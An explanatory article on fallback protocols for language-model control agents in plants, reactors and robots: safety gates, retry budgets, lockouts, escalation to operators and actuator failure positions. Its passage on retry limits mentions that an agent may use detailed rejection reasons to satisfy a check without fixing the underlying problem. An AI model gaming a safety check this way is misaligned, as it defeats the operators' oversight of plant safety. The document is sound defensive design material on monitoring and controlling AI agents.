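# Fallback protocols for autonomous control agents: lockout, escalation to an operator, and the risk of stalling

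## What is a tiered fallback protocol?

A tiered fallback protocol sets out what happens when a safety check keeps rejecting the actions proposed by an automated system's control software. This software, called a control agent, is often built on a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) and chooses actions for a physical system such as a chemical plant, a power grid or a vehicle. The check, called a safety gate, accepts or rejects each proposed action before it reaches the equipment. A single rejection is routine, but when rejections repeat, the agent first revises its proposal, then loses access to the equipment, and finally a human decides what to do.

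In a process plant, these steps build on control systems that are much older than language models, and they make little sense without those systems.

### The layers under the agent

The bottom layer consists of sensors, which measure temperature, pressure, level or flow, and actuators, the valves, pumps and heaters that change something physical. Regulatory controllers sit above them, and each uses a small fixed calculation to adjust one actuator based on one measurement. A household example is the float valve in a toilet cistern, which opens when the water level drops.

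In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulate a plant in which all the layers are visible at once. The hypothetical plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a reactor, then separates the liquids in a distillation column. Eight regulatory loops run it, each recalculating its output once a minute. Every loop has a setpoint, the value at which it keeps its measurement, and computes its output as *u* = *b* + *K*·*e* + *I*. Here *e* is the gap between setpoint and measurement, *K* sets how strongly the loop responds to that gap, *I* is a scaled running sum of past gaps, and *b* is the output in normal operation. The running sum removes the small permanent error that a loop responding only to the present gap would usually leave. The loop that controls the amount of liquid in the reactor adjusts the outlet flow, increasing it when there is too much liquid.

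The plant also has 22 alarms, which only inform, and a protective system of eleven interlocks, independent equipment that shuts things down at fixed limits regardless of what the agent or the ordinary controllers command. The setpoint for the amount of liquid in the reactor can be anywhere from 40 to 60 kilomoles (a chemist's unit of quantity). At 72 kilomoles, an interlock stops the fresh feed and the heating. It stays latched until it receives a reset request, which it accepts only once the amount has fallen below 68.4 kilomoles. Six of the interlocks also stop the whole plant. The interlocks use the true state of the simulated process, not the loops' sensors, so a faulty sensor can disrupt regulation without disrupting protection. The limits are benchmark settings, which Vyas and Mercangöz did not derive from a formal hazard study.

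The agent is the top layer of control and never moves a valve directly. It can change a setpoint within the permitted range, change the production rate, start a standby pump, request an auxiliary such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. It cannot retune a loop, shift a trip limit or bypass an interlock. The protective system can still override an accepted command, and the state of the hardware limits what any command can achieve. For example, if a vent valve has lost most of its capacity, an interlock that orders it fully open cannot restore the lost flow. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a similar order of authority on a real coating machine, where an interlock that stops a command from the operators' panel also stops the same command from the agent.

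### What a safety gate checks

A gate is useful even when the protective system has final authority, because that system acts late and mostly by stopping things. An agent can stay within every permitted range and still move the process closer to a stop.

A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee an acceptable action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a draft white paper written partly at the company Refiant, gives the example of a reactor that produces heat and has lost its cooling. A model may identify the fault correctly and then recommend a step that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow reading, exceeds the authority the site has given the model, or comes too late. In the paper's scheme, that authority can shrink during an incident but cannot grow just because the model claims to need more.

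The gates that Vyas and Mercangöz test follow this scheme. Most of them check only that the agent's record of the proposed action is complete, that the evidence it cites exists in a trusted log, that it identifies the hazard, and that authority, operating mode and procedure allow the action. A further gate predicts what the action will do to the plant by simulating the next 30 minutes twice, once with the action and once without. It scores each monitored variable by its remaining margin, which is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the protective limit, and takes the lowest score reached in each simulation. It rejects the action if the simulation with it crosses a limit, or if the lowest score is more than 0.2 below the lowest score without the action.

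The pressure in the distillation column shows how strict the gate is. Normal pressure is 1.0 bar and the trip comes at 1.35 bar, so 1.175 bar, halfway between the two, is a margin of 0.5. Suppose the pressure would peak at 1.175 bar if nobody did anything, and no other variable would come closer to its limit. The gate then rejects any action that would take the pressure above 1.245 bar, which is still well below the trip.

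Some rejections will be wrong, or at least unhelpful. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested a rule-based gate on a language model that could write new setpoints for a simulated column every five minutes. The gate intervened 590 times, 534 of them because the required product specification lay right on a safety limit, so that even a well-behaved agent ran into it. The gate also corrected 318 actively harmful proposals, and the two counts must overlap if they describe the same runs. This is a single-author preprint on one simulated column, but it matters for lockouts because a string of rejections can come from a bad agent or a badly placed limit, and counting rejections doesn't distinguish between them.

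### Revise, lock out, escalate

The first tier starts when a command is rejected. The command is not executed, and the regulatory loops keep working toward their existing setpoints. The agent receives the reasons for the rejection and submits a new version. In Vyas and Mercangöz's plant, the reasons come as codes for the failed checks, with suggested remedies. The agent may make up to four proposals per decision, including the first. The tier ends when a proposal is accepted or the agent exhausts its retry budget, which is the number of proposals or the amount of time it has before it loses control.

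The second tier, the lockout, starts when the budget is exhausted. It blocks the agent's commands from reaching the actuators until someone or something resets it. Designs differ in what the equipment does during a lockout. The simplest design is a hold, which keeps every actuator at its last commanded value. In the simulated acetone plant, after four failed proposals no new command goes out at that decision point, but the loops and interlocks keep running, so the valves still respond to the process. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a conventional controller that runs continuously in parallel and takes over when the learned controller is unavailable or produces an out-of-range setpoint, or when an operator overrides it. A stand-in of this kind, simpler and better verified than the agent, is called a fallback controller.

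A reset ends the lockout, and its conditions could be modeled on those of the latched interlocks. The reactor's high-temperature interlock trips at 348 kelvin and can be reset only below 345, which prevents it from switching on and off around the limit. Without a similar condition, a reset could return control to an agent that is still producing the kind of proposals that caused the lockout.

Escalation, the third tier, passes the decision to a human together with the information needed to make it. It starts when the lockout has not resolved the problem or when the problem lies outside the agent's authority. Misra and colleagues include a test case of the second kind, in which the agent must escalate and fails if it manipulates the plant directly. Escalating does not itself move any actuator, so whatever the lockout left in charge stays in charge until the human takes manual control, approves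 an action, resets the agent or shuts the process down. That human is often a central operator, who is responsible for many machines or process units from a supervisory station and may be busy with another of them.

Not every design has all three tiers in this order. In Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, when an agent runs out of attempts, control passes to either a conservative fallback policy or a human operator, so the second and third tiers are alternatives. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) nearly reverses the sequence for mobile robots. The robot brakes, backs up to the last position from which it had an acceptable move, searches a larger set of plans, and finally requests a human driver. In *ARC* (2026), another robotics scheme, the robot secures whatever it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies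 the responsible person and waits.

Having robots stop first relies on the strong assumption that engineers have verified the braking manoeuvre in advance for every state in which the robot may operate. Where that holds, stopping first adds little risk. It can still cause a stall, in which the system stops doing its job while it waits, so the robot paper recommends that designers report how often the fallback is triggered as well as the collision rate. A reactor full of warm liquid has no equivalent braking manoeuvre.

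### A reactor design

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible protocol for a nuclear reactor. GURU is a system of cooperating software agents from the company MSBAI, and its most demanding proposed use is in a transportable microreactor that produces roughly 100 kilowatts of heat. Rotating drums around the core control the reactor's power. Each drum reflects neutrons except in one sector, which absorbs them. Turning that sector toward the core slows the chain reaction, and turning it away speeds the reaction up.

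The controller samples many possible sequences of drum movements, runs each through a simplified physical model, and scores it on how well it tracks the power target, how well it stays within temperature and safety limits, and how smoothly the drums move. It applies the first movement of the best sequence, then plans again. In the full design, a learned model may also propose movements, but it does not make safety decisions. Before any command reaches a drum, roughly 100 variations of a validated physics simulation test the proposed action against hard limits on reactivity (how far the chain reaction is from steady), fuel temperature and the working range of the heat pipes. A high score on other measures cannot offset a breach of any of these limits.

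When the top-ranked proposal would cross a limit, the system discards it, applies a conventional protective action based on physics, and then calls the human supervisor. It doesn't allow a set number of revisions first, because the controller replans at every step anyway and a core this small heats and cools too quickly to leave much time for them. The order matters because Grosvenor and colleagues have in mind sites with no crew, where the command link may be degraded or absent. The call may not reach the supervisor, so the protective action has to be enough on its own.

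None of this has run on a reactor. Grosvenor and colleagues describe the rejection gate as a research target, not a measured result, and the escalation to a human as only designed. They have built a simplified simulation of the controller and of its scoring against limits, so there is no data on how often the gate would reject a sound action or how the core would behave after a rejection.

### Fail-safe, fail-degraded, fail-operational

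Engineers have terms for what a system can still do after part of it fails, but they use them loosely. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) found that these terms were undefined or in conflict across the literature on vehicles. They proposed definitions based on a safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. For a fallback protocol, it helps to add that the system can stay in that state for as long as needed.

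A system is fail-safe for a given fault if it stops doing its job and moves to a defined condition that keeps it in a safe state. A lawnmower whose blade stops when the user lets go of the handle is fail-safe. A fail-degraded system keeps doing its job safely, but below its normal performance. Stolte and colleagues' example is a car engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) describes a similar fallback for traffic signals, which switch to fixed-time plans that keep traffic moving. A fail-operational system, such as an office server with two power supplies that can each carry the full load, loses nothing its users would notice. A system is fail-unsafe if no safe state is available.

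Each label applies to a particular combination of faults and a particular level of the system. Stolte and colleagues show this with an electronically controlled steering system with two motors. Motor A fails and goes slack, which is fail-safe behaviour for that motor. If motor B can supply the full steering force alone, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If motor B is weaker but still strong enough to steer safely, the steering is fail-degraded. Without motor B, a slack motor A would leave the driver of a moving car unable to steer.

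The taxonomy covers faults in vehicle electronics, which are not quite the same as an agent's proposals failing a check, but its point about levels applies to both. An agent that falls silent after a lockout has itself failed safely, but whether the plant has too depends on what is still controlling it and what the process is doing at that moment.

### The process during a refusal

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, warns that a fallback is not automatically safe, because a safe stop, a call to a human and a backup controller each work only under certain conditions. In the simulated acetone plant, for example, one fault is a leak of 100 kilomoles an hour from the drum that collects condensed liquid at the top of the column. The drum's level loop responds by cutting the flow of product out of the drum, which is normally 73.2 kilomoles an hour. Even with that flow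 at zero, the drum still loses about 27 kilomoles an hour if the other flows stay at their normal values. A drum that held 30 kilomoles would reach its low-level trip, at 10.6 kilomoles, in less than three quarters of an hour, and that trip stops the plant.

If the agent misreads the leak and spends those minutes proposing actions that would make things worse, the gate can correctly reject every one and the drum will still empty. In Vyas and Mercangöz's benchmark, the simulation pauses while the agent decides, so slow revisions use up no process time. In a real plant, the liquid keeps draining during the revisions, the lockout, and the wait for an operator to respond.

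## How many rejected actions should it take to lock an agent out?

In published process-control experiments, language-model agents typically get four to six proposals per decision. Vyas and Mercangöz allow four in their simulated acetone plant, and two other studies from the same group allow a first proposal and up to five revisions. A limit in this range suits some faults and models much better than others, mainly because some agents change their proposal after a rejection and others repeat it. Designers have to decide which rejections to count before they choose a number.

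### Which rejections should count

A gate may reject a proposal because the command is malformed, evidence for it is missing, a simulation predicts harm, or the gate has no rule for the hazard involved. These reasons call for different responses, and only predicted harm is strong evidence that the agent is making dangerous choices.

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, separate most of these cases for household robots. Their system, SafeGate, screens a person's command before the robot plans anything. A language model lists the possible hazards, rates how severe and how preventable each one is, and notes what information is missing. Fixed rules then turn that list into a decision, and the first rule that applies wins:

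1. Reject the command if it involves a severe hazard that no precaution would prevent, such as throwing a knife at a person.
2. Defer if the hazard is severe and the system cannot tell whether a precaution would prevent it.
3. Defer if a hazard matches nothing in the system's library of known hazards.
4. Defer if critical information is missing, or if the model is unsure that it has identified a critical hazard correctly.
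5. Otherwise, authorise the command.

When the system defers, it asks a human a question that depends on the rule. If someone tells the robot to bring a bottle to a person in the bedroom, the system may need to ask what is in the bottle, and it can rerun the check once it has an answer. A hazard missing from the library is harder to resolve because someone first has to write the conditions that would prevent it.

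The system gives each authorised command a task safety contract, which lists conditions that must hold throughout the task, conditions that must hold before particular actions, and conditions that stop the robot. If the robot's plan breaks the contract, the planner gets a set number of attempts to repair the plan. If they all fail, the system rejects the command it had authorised.

SafeGate screens people's commands, but the same distinctions work for an agent's proposals. Predicted harm should count towards a lockout, but missing evidence should count only if the agent resubmits the action without obtaining that evidence. Misra and colleagues treat "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions when evidence is poor or authority is lacking, so an agent that responds to a rejection by requesting a second flow reading has not failed again. An unknown hazard should go to a human the first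 time, since rewording the proposal won't supply the missing rule. Malformed commands are harmless and often easy to fix, so they could have a separate counter with a higher limit.

SafeGate's results show how much it could matter whether deferrals count as rejections. On Obi and colleagues' own benchmark, SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands and wrongly blocked 6 of the 83 safe ones, four of them by deferring. GPT-4o, prompted without SafeGate's rules, also authorised no unsafe commands, but it blocked 40 of the safe ones, all by deferring. If deferrals counted as rejections, a gate as cautious as GPT-4o would keep locking out agents that had done nothing wrong.

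### Counts, clocks and single violations

The simplest trigger is a run of consecutive rejections, where the count resets whenever the gate accepts an action. This detects a stuck agent but misses one that alternates between harmful and harmless proposals. "Do nothing" is usually a permitted action, so such an agent could have half its proposals rejected all day without reaching two rejections in a row.

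A cumulative count would catch that agent, but it also rises for a sound one. If an agent makes one decision a minute and the gate wrongly rejects 5% of its first proposals, the count grows by 72 a day. The count therefore needs a time window. At that rate a sound agent would collect about three rejections an hour, so ten in an hour would be suspicious, but ten since installation would mean very little. Some data-centre power supplies similarly count voltage disturbances within a time window.

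A time limit directly caps how long the process waits for a decision. It applies whatever the cause of the delay, so a slow connection to a cloud-hosted model could use up all the allowed time even if no action is rejected.

Some events justify an immediate lockout. In SafeGate, any breach of the contract while the robot is moving halts it, and the monitor then blocks every later action. The planner gets several chances to repair a plan that fails a check before execution, which makes sense because the plan has not yet affected anything. Applying the immediate lockout to predicted breaches too would make the gate's errors much more disruptive. If one in a hundred of those 72 false rejections a day were labeled "severe", the agent would lose control without good reason about five times a week.

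Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) propose a graded response in *Assured Autonomy*. Crossing a hard threshold narrows the set of actions the agent may take. In the acetone plant, for example, an agent might no longer be allowed to raise the production rate but could still lower it. If the breaches persist, the system switches to a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a human must authorise each action before it takes effect.

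Dai and colleagues also track proposals that succeed only after correction. In their design, a separate optimisation step can adjust a proposal that is not quite feasible, and repeated adjustments are a warning sign that can trigger narrower permissions or human review. This rule would catch an agent that always succeeded on its third attempt, which a limit of three consecutive rejections would never stop. They recommend setting the thresholds by weighing missed problems against false alarms, delay and reviewers' workload. The paper is conceptual, so it has no experimental results showing where that balance lies.

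### Does another attempt help?

Retry budgets only make sense if a rejected agent has a fair chance of improving its proposal. Vyas and Mercangöz have tested this in several settings, starting with a small heater that had to stay between 25 and 27°C. In *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2024), a language model decided whether the heater should be on or off, and a second agent checked the decision and could send it back.

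GPT-3.5 got 40% of its first decisions wrong. After revision, 37% of those were still wrong, so its second attempts were about as accurate as its first. GPT-4 got 8 of 128 first decisions wrong, and revision fixed 3 of the 8. Eight errors are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that a better model's remaining errors may be harder to correct.

GPT-4 also made only about one decision every 19 seconds, and the heater stayed in its previous state between decisions. The temperature was out of range for more than half of the 40-minute run, the worst result of the four models tested, even though 96% of GPT-4's decisions were correct after revision.

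*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, the 2025 paper by Vyas and Mercangöz, develops this into a full loop. When a monitoring agent detects a deviation, an action agent proposes a move, and a digital twin (a software model of the plant) simulates the result. A validation agent compares that result with the limits and either approves the move or reports which limits it breaks. After a rejection, a reprompting agent rewrites the action agent's instructions to include the violations and suggested corrections. The loop repeats until a proposal passes. If the allowed attempts run out first, a fallback policy or a human takes over.

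In the paper's first experiment, Vyas and Mercangöz tested fault recovery as a route-finding problem. They generated random finite state machines, which list the states a system can be in and the permitted moves between them. Each machine had 4 to 25 states. They asked each model for a valid route from a fault state to normal operation, with up to five reprompts. The abstract gives the number of machines as 180, but the result tables cover 200, with 20 at each of ten sizes. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route every time, averaging fewer than 0.6 reprompts per machine at every size.

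Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, did far worse. On the 20 machines with 25 states, it was right the first time on five, and reprompting corrected only one of the other 15. If every retry had also had a 25% chance of success, about 11 of the 15 would have succeeded. Some machines were probably harder than others, which would explain part of the gap. But Vyas and Mercangöz also report that several models ignored the instruction to avoid routes they had already tried, and that most of the retries produced one of those routes again.

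The second experiment used two laboratory heaters, one of them with a fan blowing on it. The agent set the power of both to keep their average temperature at a target. One check rejected any proposal that would not bring the average closer to the target, and another rejected power settings outside the permitted range. On the physical heaters, GPT-3.5's average error was 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a conventional controller. On the digital twin, the errors were 0.62 and 0.21 degrees, respectively. The abstract describes the performance as similar, but the agent's error on the twin was about three times the conventional controller's.

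The timing results matter more for a retry budget. A decision took 34 seconds on average with the physical heaters and 12 seconds with the twin. The twin paused while the model was working, but the physical heaters kept running on the previous command, so their temperatures changed between proposals. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute most of the extra reprompts and delay to this mismatch. On a live process, slow revisions can lead to more rejections.

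Neither experiment tested the hand-over. When the budget ran out, the route-finding test kept the last route and the heater test applied the best action available. The results show how often agents recover within a budget, but not whether the plant would have been safe after a lockout.

### A budget measured in time

In the design Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Detection to Action*, control goes to a safety system if no plan passes the checks within a set time limit. Their reactor experiments also allowed at most five reprompts before a fixed fallback policy took over. They count every run that ended this way as a failure, even if the plant kept operating, so the failure rate is close to a lockout rate.

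One of the simulated faults left the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed. GPT-4.1-mini recovered in all ten runs, usually after about two reprompts. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on its first attempt in four runs and failed in all six that needed a revision. A limit of one revision would probably have stopped GPT-4.1-mini in runs it went on to solve. Giving GPT-4o-mini five revisions only used up time.

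The value of a retry also depended on the fault. In a simulated mixing plant with four tanks, GPT-4o-mini eventually recovered from every rejected plan when the fault was a leak, a blockage or a failed pump. It recovered in 44% of the runs that needed correction when a pump was degraded, and in 33% when a sensor was faulty. With the degraded pump, it kept switching on the main pump even though the chosen recovery plan didn't call for it. Vyas and colleagues conclude that revision can fix a passing mistake, but not a persistent misunderstanding of which component has failed.

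The experiments had only ten runs per fault, and both models are small by current standards. Newer models would probably need fewer revisions, but these experiments can't show whether their remaining errors would be any easier to correct through revision.

### How often would a sound agent be locked out?

A retry budget can also stop an agent whose proposals are fine, if the gate wrongly rejects several in a row. Take an agent that makes one decision a minute, or 1,440 a day, and a gate that wrongly rejects 5% of its first proposals. That rate is only illustrative, though it is close to the 7% of safe commands that SafeGate blocked. The agent is locked out after three rejections on the same decision. If the rejections are independent, the expected number of false lockouts per day is

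1,440 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.18,

or one every five or six days.

Independence is a poor assumption here. A gate with fixed rules gives the same answer to the same proposal, and an agent may repeat whatever the gate objected to. If each later rejection has a probability of 0.5, the figure becomes

1,440 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 18,

or one every 80 minutes. The table shows the same calculation for other limits, assuming that someone resets the agent immediately after each lockout.

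| Rejections before lockout | False lockouts per day, independent | False lockouts per day, later rejections at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 72 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 36 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 18 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.00045 | 4.5 |
| 10 | practically none | 0.14 |

A limit of three is more than enough if errors are independent, but if they tend to repeat, the limit has to be ten to keep lockouts below 0.18 a day. It is often more useful to make repetition less likely, for example by giving the agent a specific reason for the rejection and an alternative to try. With a limit of three, cutting the chance of another rejection from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces lockouts from 18 a day to about 2.9.

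If the gate's limit is in the wrong place, as it was in Rosenthal's simulated distillation column, allowing more attempts would only delay the lockout. The remedy is to correct the limit or the specification.

### Reclosers and burner controls

Electrical engineers have used attempt counters for decades in reclosers, which are circuit breakers on overhead power lines. A recloser opens when it detects a fault, waits briefly and closes again. Many faults are temporary, such as a branch brushing against a wire, so the line often works when power returns. If the fault is still there, the recloser opens again. A common setting allows three reclosing attempts, and after the fourth opening the device locks open until a person closes it, either on site or remotely. If the line stays free of faults for a set time after a reclosure, the counter returns to zero.

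Repeating the same action makes sense for a recloser because a branch touching the line may have fallen clear. An agent that resubmits the same proposal a few seconds later is much less likely to get a different answer, unless the process has changed or new evidence has arrived. An agent's retry limit should therefore depend on whether the proposal has changed.

Burner controls are stricter because a failed attempt can create a hazard. The control opens the fuel valve, starts the igniter and gives the flame detector a few seconds to find a flame. If there is none, it closes the valve. Some controls then blow air through the chamber to clear unburned fuel and try again a limited number of times, while others lock out after the first failure. The lockout typically requires a manual reset, so that someone can find out why the burner didn't light. Pressing the reset button repeatedly bypasses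 that check, and with an oil burner it can leave enough fuel in the chamber for a violent ignition.

Agents should arguably get more attempts than burners get, because a rejected proposal leaves no fuel behind. The warning about resets still applies. If false lockouts occur every 80 minutes, operators may start resetting the agent without investigating the cause, and the counter will no longer protect anything.

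### Choosing between a low and a high limit

A low limit produces more false lockouts, and a high one lets the process drift for longer. How much the drift matters depends on the process. The slowest decision with the physical heaters took 73 seconds, including revisions. In that time, the leaking drum in the acetone plant would lose only about half a kilomole of the 19.4 kilomoles it can lose before it trips. A car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about a kilometre.

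Allowing more attempts also makes it more likely that a harmful action will get past the gate. If a gate misses 2% of harmful proposals, and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 6% after three such proposals and 18% after ten. Two other robot safeguards in Obi and colleagues' benchmark missed far more, authorising 26 and 39 of the 100 unsafe commands. Detailed reasons for each rejection may add to the risk, because an agent can use them to satisfy the check without solving the underlying problem.

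Combining a time limit with a count of rejections makes sense. The time limit should be based on the time to hazard, which is how long the process takes to reach a dangerous limit if nothing further is done. For the drum, that is about 43 minutes. If the fallback controller needs 10 minutes to steady the level and the designers want to leave 15 for an operator, the agent can have at most 18. Within that time, the experiments support locking the agent out after about three to five rejections, or sooner if the gate rejects essentially the same action twice for the same reason. A third identical attempt is unlikely to help, whether the agent or the gate is at fault.

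Running out of attempts on one decision doesn't have to trigger a full lockout. In the acetone plant, the agent can try again at the next decision point. A designer could reserve the lockout for several failed decisions within an hour. If the 18 failed decisions a day in the example occurred at random, three would fall within the same clock hour about once a day, so requiring three would reduce false lockouts from 18 a day to about one.

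Whether one false lockout a day is acceptable depends on what the equipment does next. If a good fallback controller takes over, the plant may lose only a little production, so a low limit does little harm. But a false lockout that freezes every valve while a vessel is filling could start the incident the gate is meant to prevent.

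## What does a lockout do to the actuators?

A lockout can cut off the agent or the equipment. In an agent lockout, the agent loses its permission to send commands, while the ordinary controllers keep adjusting the valves and motors. In an equipment lockout, the valves and motors stop responding to everyone, including those controllers and the operator. (Maintenance crews also use the word for isolating a machine from its energy supply and padlocking the switch before anyone works on it, which is a separate procedure.)

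The choice can matter a lot, as with the leaking drum in Vyas and Mercangöz's acetone plant. If the lockout cuts off only the agent, the level loop still shuts off the product flow, and the drum takes about 43 minutes to reach its low-level trip. If the lockout also froze the product valve at its normal setting, product would keep flowing out and the drum would trip in less than 12 minutes.

An agent lockout has its own weakness, because the ordinary controllers keep working toward whatever setpoints the agent left behind. If the agent raised the setpoint for liquid in the reactor to 60 kilomoles, the top of its permitted range, shortly before the lockout, the loop will hold the liquid there, 12 kilomoles below the trip. A setpoint of 50 would leave a margin of 22. An agent lockout also leaves machinery moving, so it doesn't help someone whose sleeve is caught in a conveyor. That person needs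 an equipment lockout, even though it takes control away from everyone, not just the agent.

### Where the valves end up

Designers can set a lockout to do one of four things to an actuator: hold its last value, remove its power, send it to a preset position, or return it to the ordinary controller. Many control valves, for example, use compressed air to push against a spring. If the air supply fails, the spring moves a fail-open valve fully open or a fail-closed valve fully closed. A valve with no spring, including most valves driven by an electric motor, stays roughly where it was, which engineers call failing in place.

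Engineers pick the failure position according to the hazard. A fuel valve normally fails closed. The cooling-water valve on a reactor that produces heat normally fails open, since too much cooling is usually less dangerous than too little. Failing in place suits a valve when fully open and fully closed would both be worse than its current setting.

A reactor of this kind might have its cooling valve 40% open and its feed valve 60% open when the lockout begins. The preset positions in the table are only examples.

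| Output after the lockout | Cooling valve (fails open) | Feed valve (fails closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Stays at 40% | Stays at 60% |
| Remove power | Opens fully | Closes |
| Preset position | Moves to 70% | Moves to 20% |
| Ordinary controller | Follows the reactor temperature | Follows the feed-flow setpoint |

Removing power gives the most predictable result because it doesn't depend on software, sensors or an air supply. It also stops production, and the combination can be bad even if each valve fails to a sensible position. For example, a vessel will overfill if its outlet fails closed and its inlet fails in place. A preset position allows a compromise, such as reduced feed with extra cooling, but the valve needs power and a working signal to reach it. Only the ordinary controller responds to what the process does next, and it needs a working sensor.

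A fail-open valve does not open when the agent is locked out, unless the lockout also cuts its air. The valve moves to its failure position when it loses air or electricity, and an agent lockout by itself causes neither. Many industrial output modules have another setting for lost communication, which either holds the last value or sends a preset one. That setting may not take effect either, because the module is still communicating normally with the controller above it. Designers therefore have to specify separately what each valve does on loss of air, loss of signal and loss of the agent.

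If the agent has been moving a valve directly, the valve can jump when it returns to its ordinary controller. The jump comes from *I*, the running sum in the loop's formula for valve position, *u* = *b* + *K*·*e* + *I*. Suppose the valve is at 40%, *b* is 50% and *K*·*e* is 6%. *I* has to start at −16% for the valve to stay at 40% when control switches. If *I* is still zero, the valve jumps to 56%. Industrial controllers can set the starting value of *I* automatically if an engineer has configured them to do so. The acetone plant avoids the problem because its agent changes only setpoints, so the loops never stop running.

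### Stop categories for machines

For machines, the standard IEC 60204-1 classifies stops by what happens to the power. A drive manual from JVL reproduces the definitions of the first two categories from the European edition, and Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises all three:

- Category 0 removes power from the actuators immediately. This is an uncontrolled stop, so the machine coasts unless something else brakes it.
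- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then removes it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

A hold is not a stop of any category if the machine is moving. A conveyor motor that holds its last commanded speed of one metre a second keeps running at that speed. A category 2 stop would halt the belt and keep the motor energised, which is useful on a lifting axis if the motor has to support the load.

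An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, and the standard, as quoted in the same JVL manual, leaves the choice to a risk assessment. *Stop Category*, a glossary from the sensor maker wenglor, adds that category 2 is for changes of operating mode and may not be used for a shutdown in case of danger. This is presumably because a powered motor can still move if its controller fails.

Cutting the power immediately can be more dangerous than braking the machine first. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep out of the machine's working area while it coasts down. A heavy spindle may take a long time to stop on its own, but a powered drive can brake it much sooner, so a category 1 stop, which keeps the power on until the machine has stopped, could shorten how long people are at risk.

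ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, requires an emergency stop to halt hazardous movements in an appropriate manner, "without creating additional hazards and without any further intervention". This can include a suitable rate of deceleration, the right stop category or a fixed shutdown sequence. The stop must override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. ISO notes that brakes, and the magnetic chucks that hold workpieces in place, may therefore have to keep running. If an emergency stop switched off a grinding machine's chuck while the wheel was still turning, the wheel could throw the workpiece across the room.

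ISO also requires a design that lets people press the button without first considering the consequences. A worker who sees a colleague in danger has no time to work out whether the load will drop, so the designer must settle that in advance. The same applies to a lockout, because it begins without anyone present having thought about the state of the process.

ISO 13850 covers machinery and defines an emergency stop as one triggered by a single human action, so it doesn't directly govern an automatic lockout on a chemical reactor. It also exempts machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce. Its rule that an emergency stop must not create additional hazards is still a good design test for a lockout. For each actuator, the designers should be able to explain why its final position is no more dangerous than the one it left.

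### Letting stops through a closed gate

Safety gates usually fail closed, meaning they reject a command if they can't complete their checks. This is sensible for a command to start a conveyor but could be disastrous for a command to stop one, because the fault that disables the gate may also be the reason for the stop.

D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues address this problem in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). Their software, XAIR, sits between the programs that propose actions and the controllers that carry them out. It is mainly designed for commands that go out of date. In their example, a language-model planner sends a command to restart a conveyor at an assembly station. Before the command arrives, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command is still well formed, but it would now start a belt that someone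 may have their hands in. Each proposal lists the conditions it relies on, such as "the line is running", and XAIR checks them again just before release.

XAIR skips nearly all of these checks for a stop. It releases any correctly formatted stop, regardless of the stop's age or listed conditions, even if the database that describes the plant is unavailable. If several commands for the same equipment arrive together, the stop takes priority.

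An exemption like this would be dangerous if an agent could claim it for other actions. In XAIR, the operator's policy assigns each type of action to a class, such as stop, start, motion, reset or shutdown, and the agent has no field for stating one. The agent gets the exemption only when it requests an action that the operator has listed as a stop. If the operator forgets to list a type of stop, XAIR checks it like any other command.

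The operator should base that list on how each action affects the hazard, not on whether its name includes "stop". Stopping a conveyor usually reduces the danger, but stopping the cooling pump on a hot reactor increases it. Shutdown is a separate class in XAIR and goes through the normal checks, which makes sense for a process that has to shut down in a particular order.

A stop also has to block commands that are already on their way. XAIR records the time of each stop and rejects any command an agent decided on before then for the same equipment. D'Agati and colleagues tested this by submitting a resume command, delaying its final check by 40 milliseconds, and sending a stop up to 60 milliseconds after the command. They ran 330 trials in each of XAIR's two release modes. Without the rule, the resume command went out after the stop in 238 trials in one mode and 245 in the other. With the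 rule, this never happened, and XAIR still released every valid command in the control trials.

These tests ran on a single computer. The rule cannot recall a command that has already left XAIR, and it doesn't replace safety hardware. Emergency stops and other safety-rated functions go through dedicated safety controllers, not XAIR.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a more restrictive arrangement for robots. A human operator digitally signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and limits, and the gate rejects anything outside it. The gate also rejects actions if the mission has expired, the gate's information about the robot is out of date, or the checking software hits an error. For emergencies, the paper proposes a small set of pre-authorised actions under a separate policy: stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position,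 or ask a human for help.

Each of these emergency actions would have narrow conditions attached, and an early mistake in the project shows why. In one scenario, the robot was supposed to return to base only if its battery was low, but the signed mission left that condition out, so the gate accepted an unwanted return to base. Once the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

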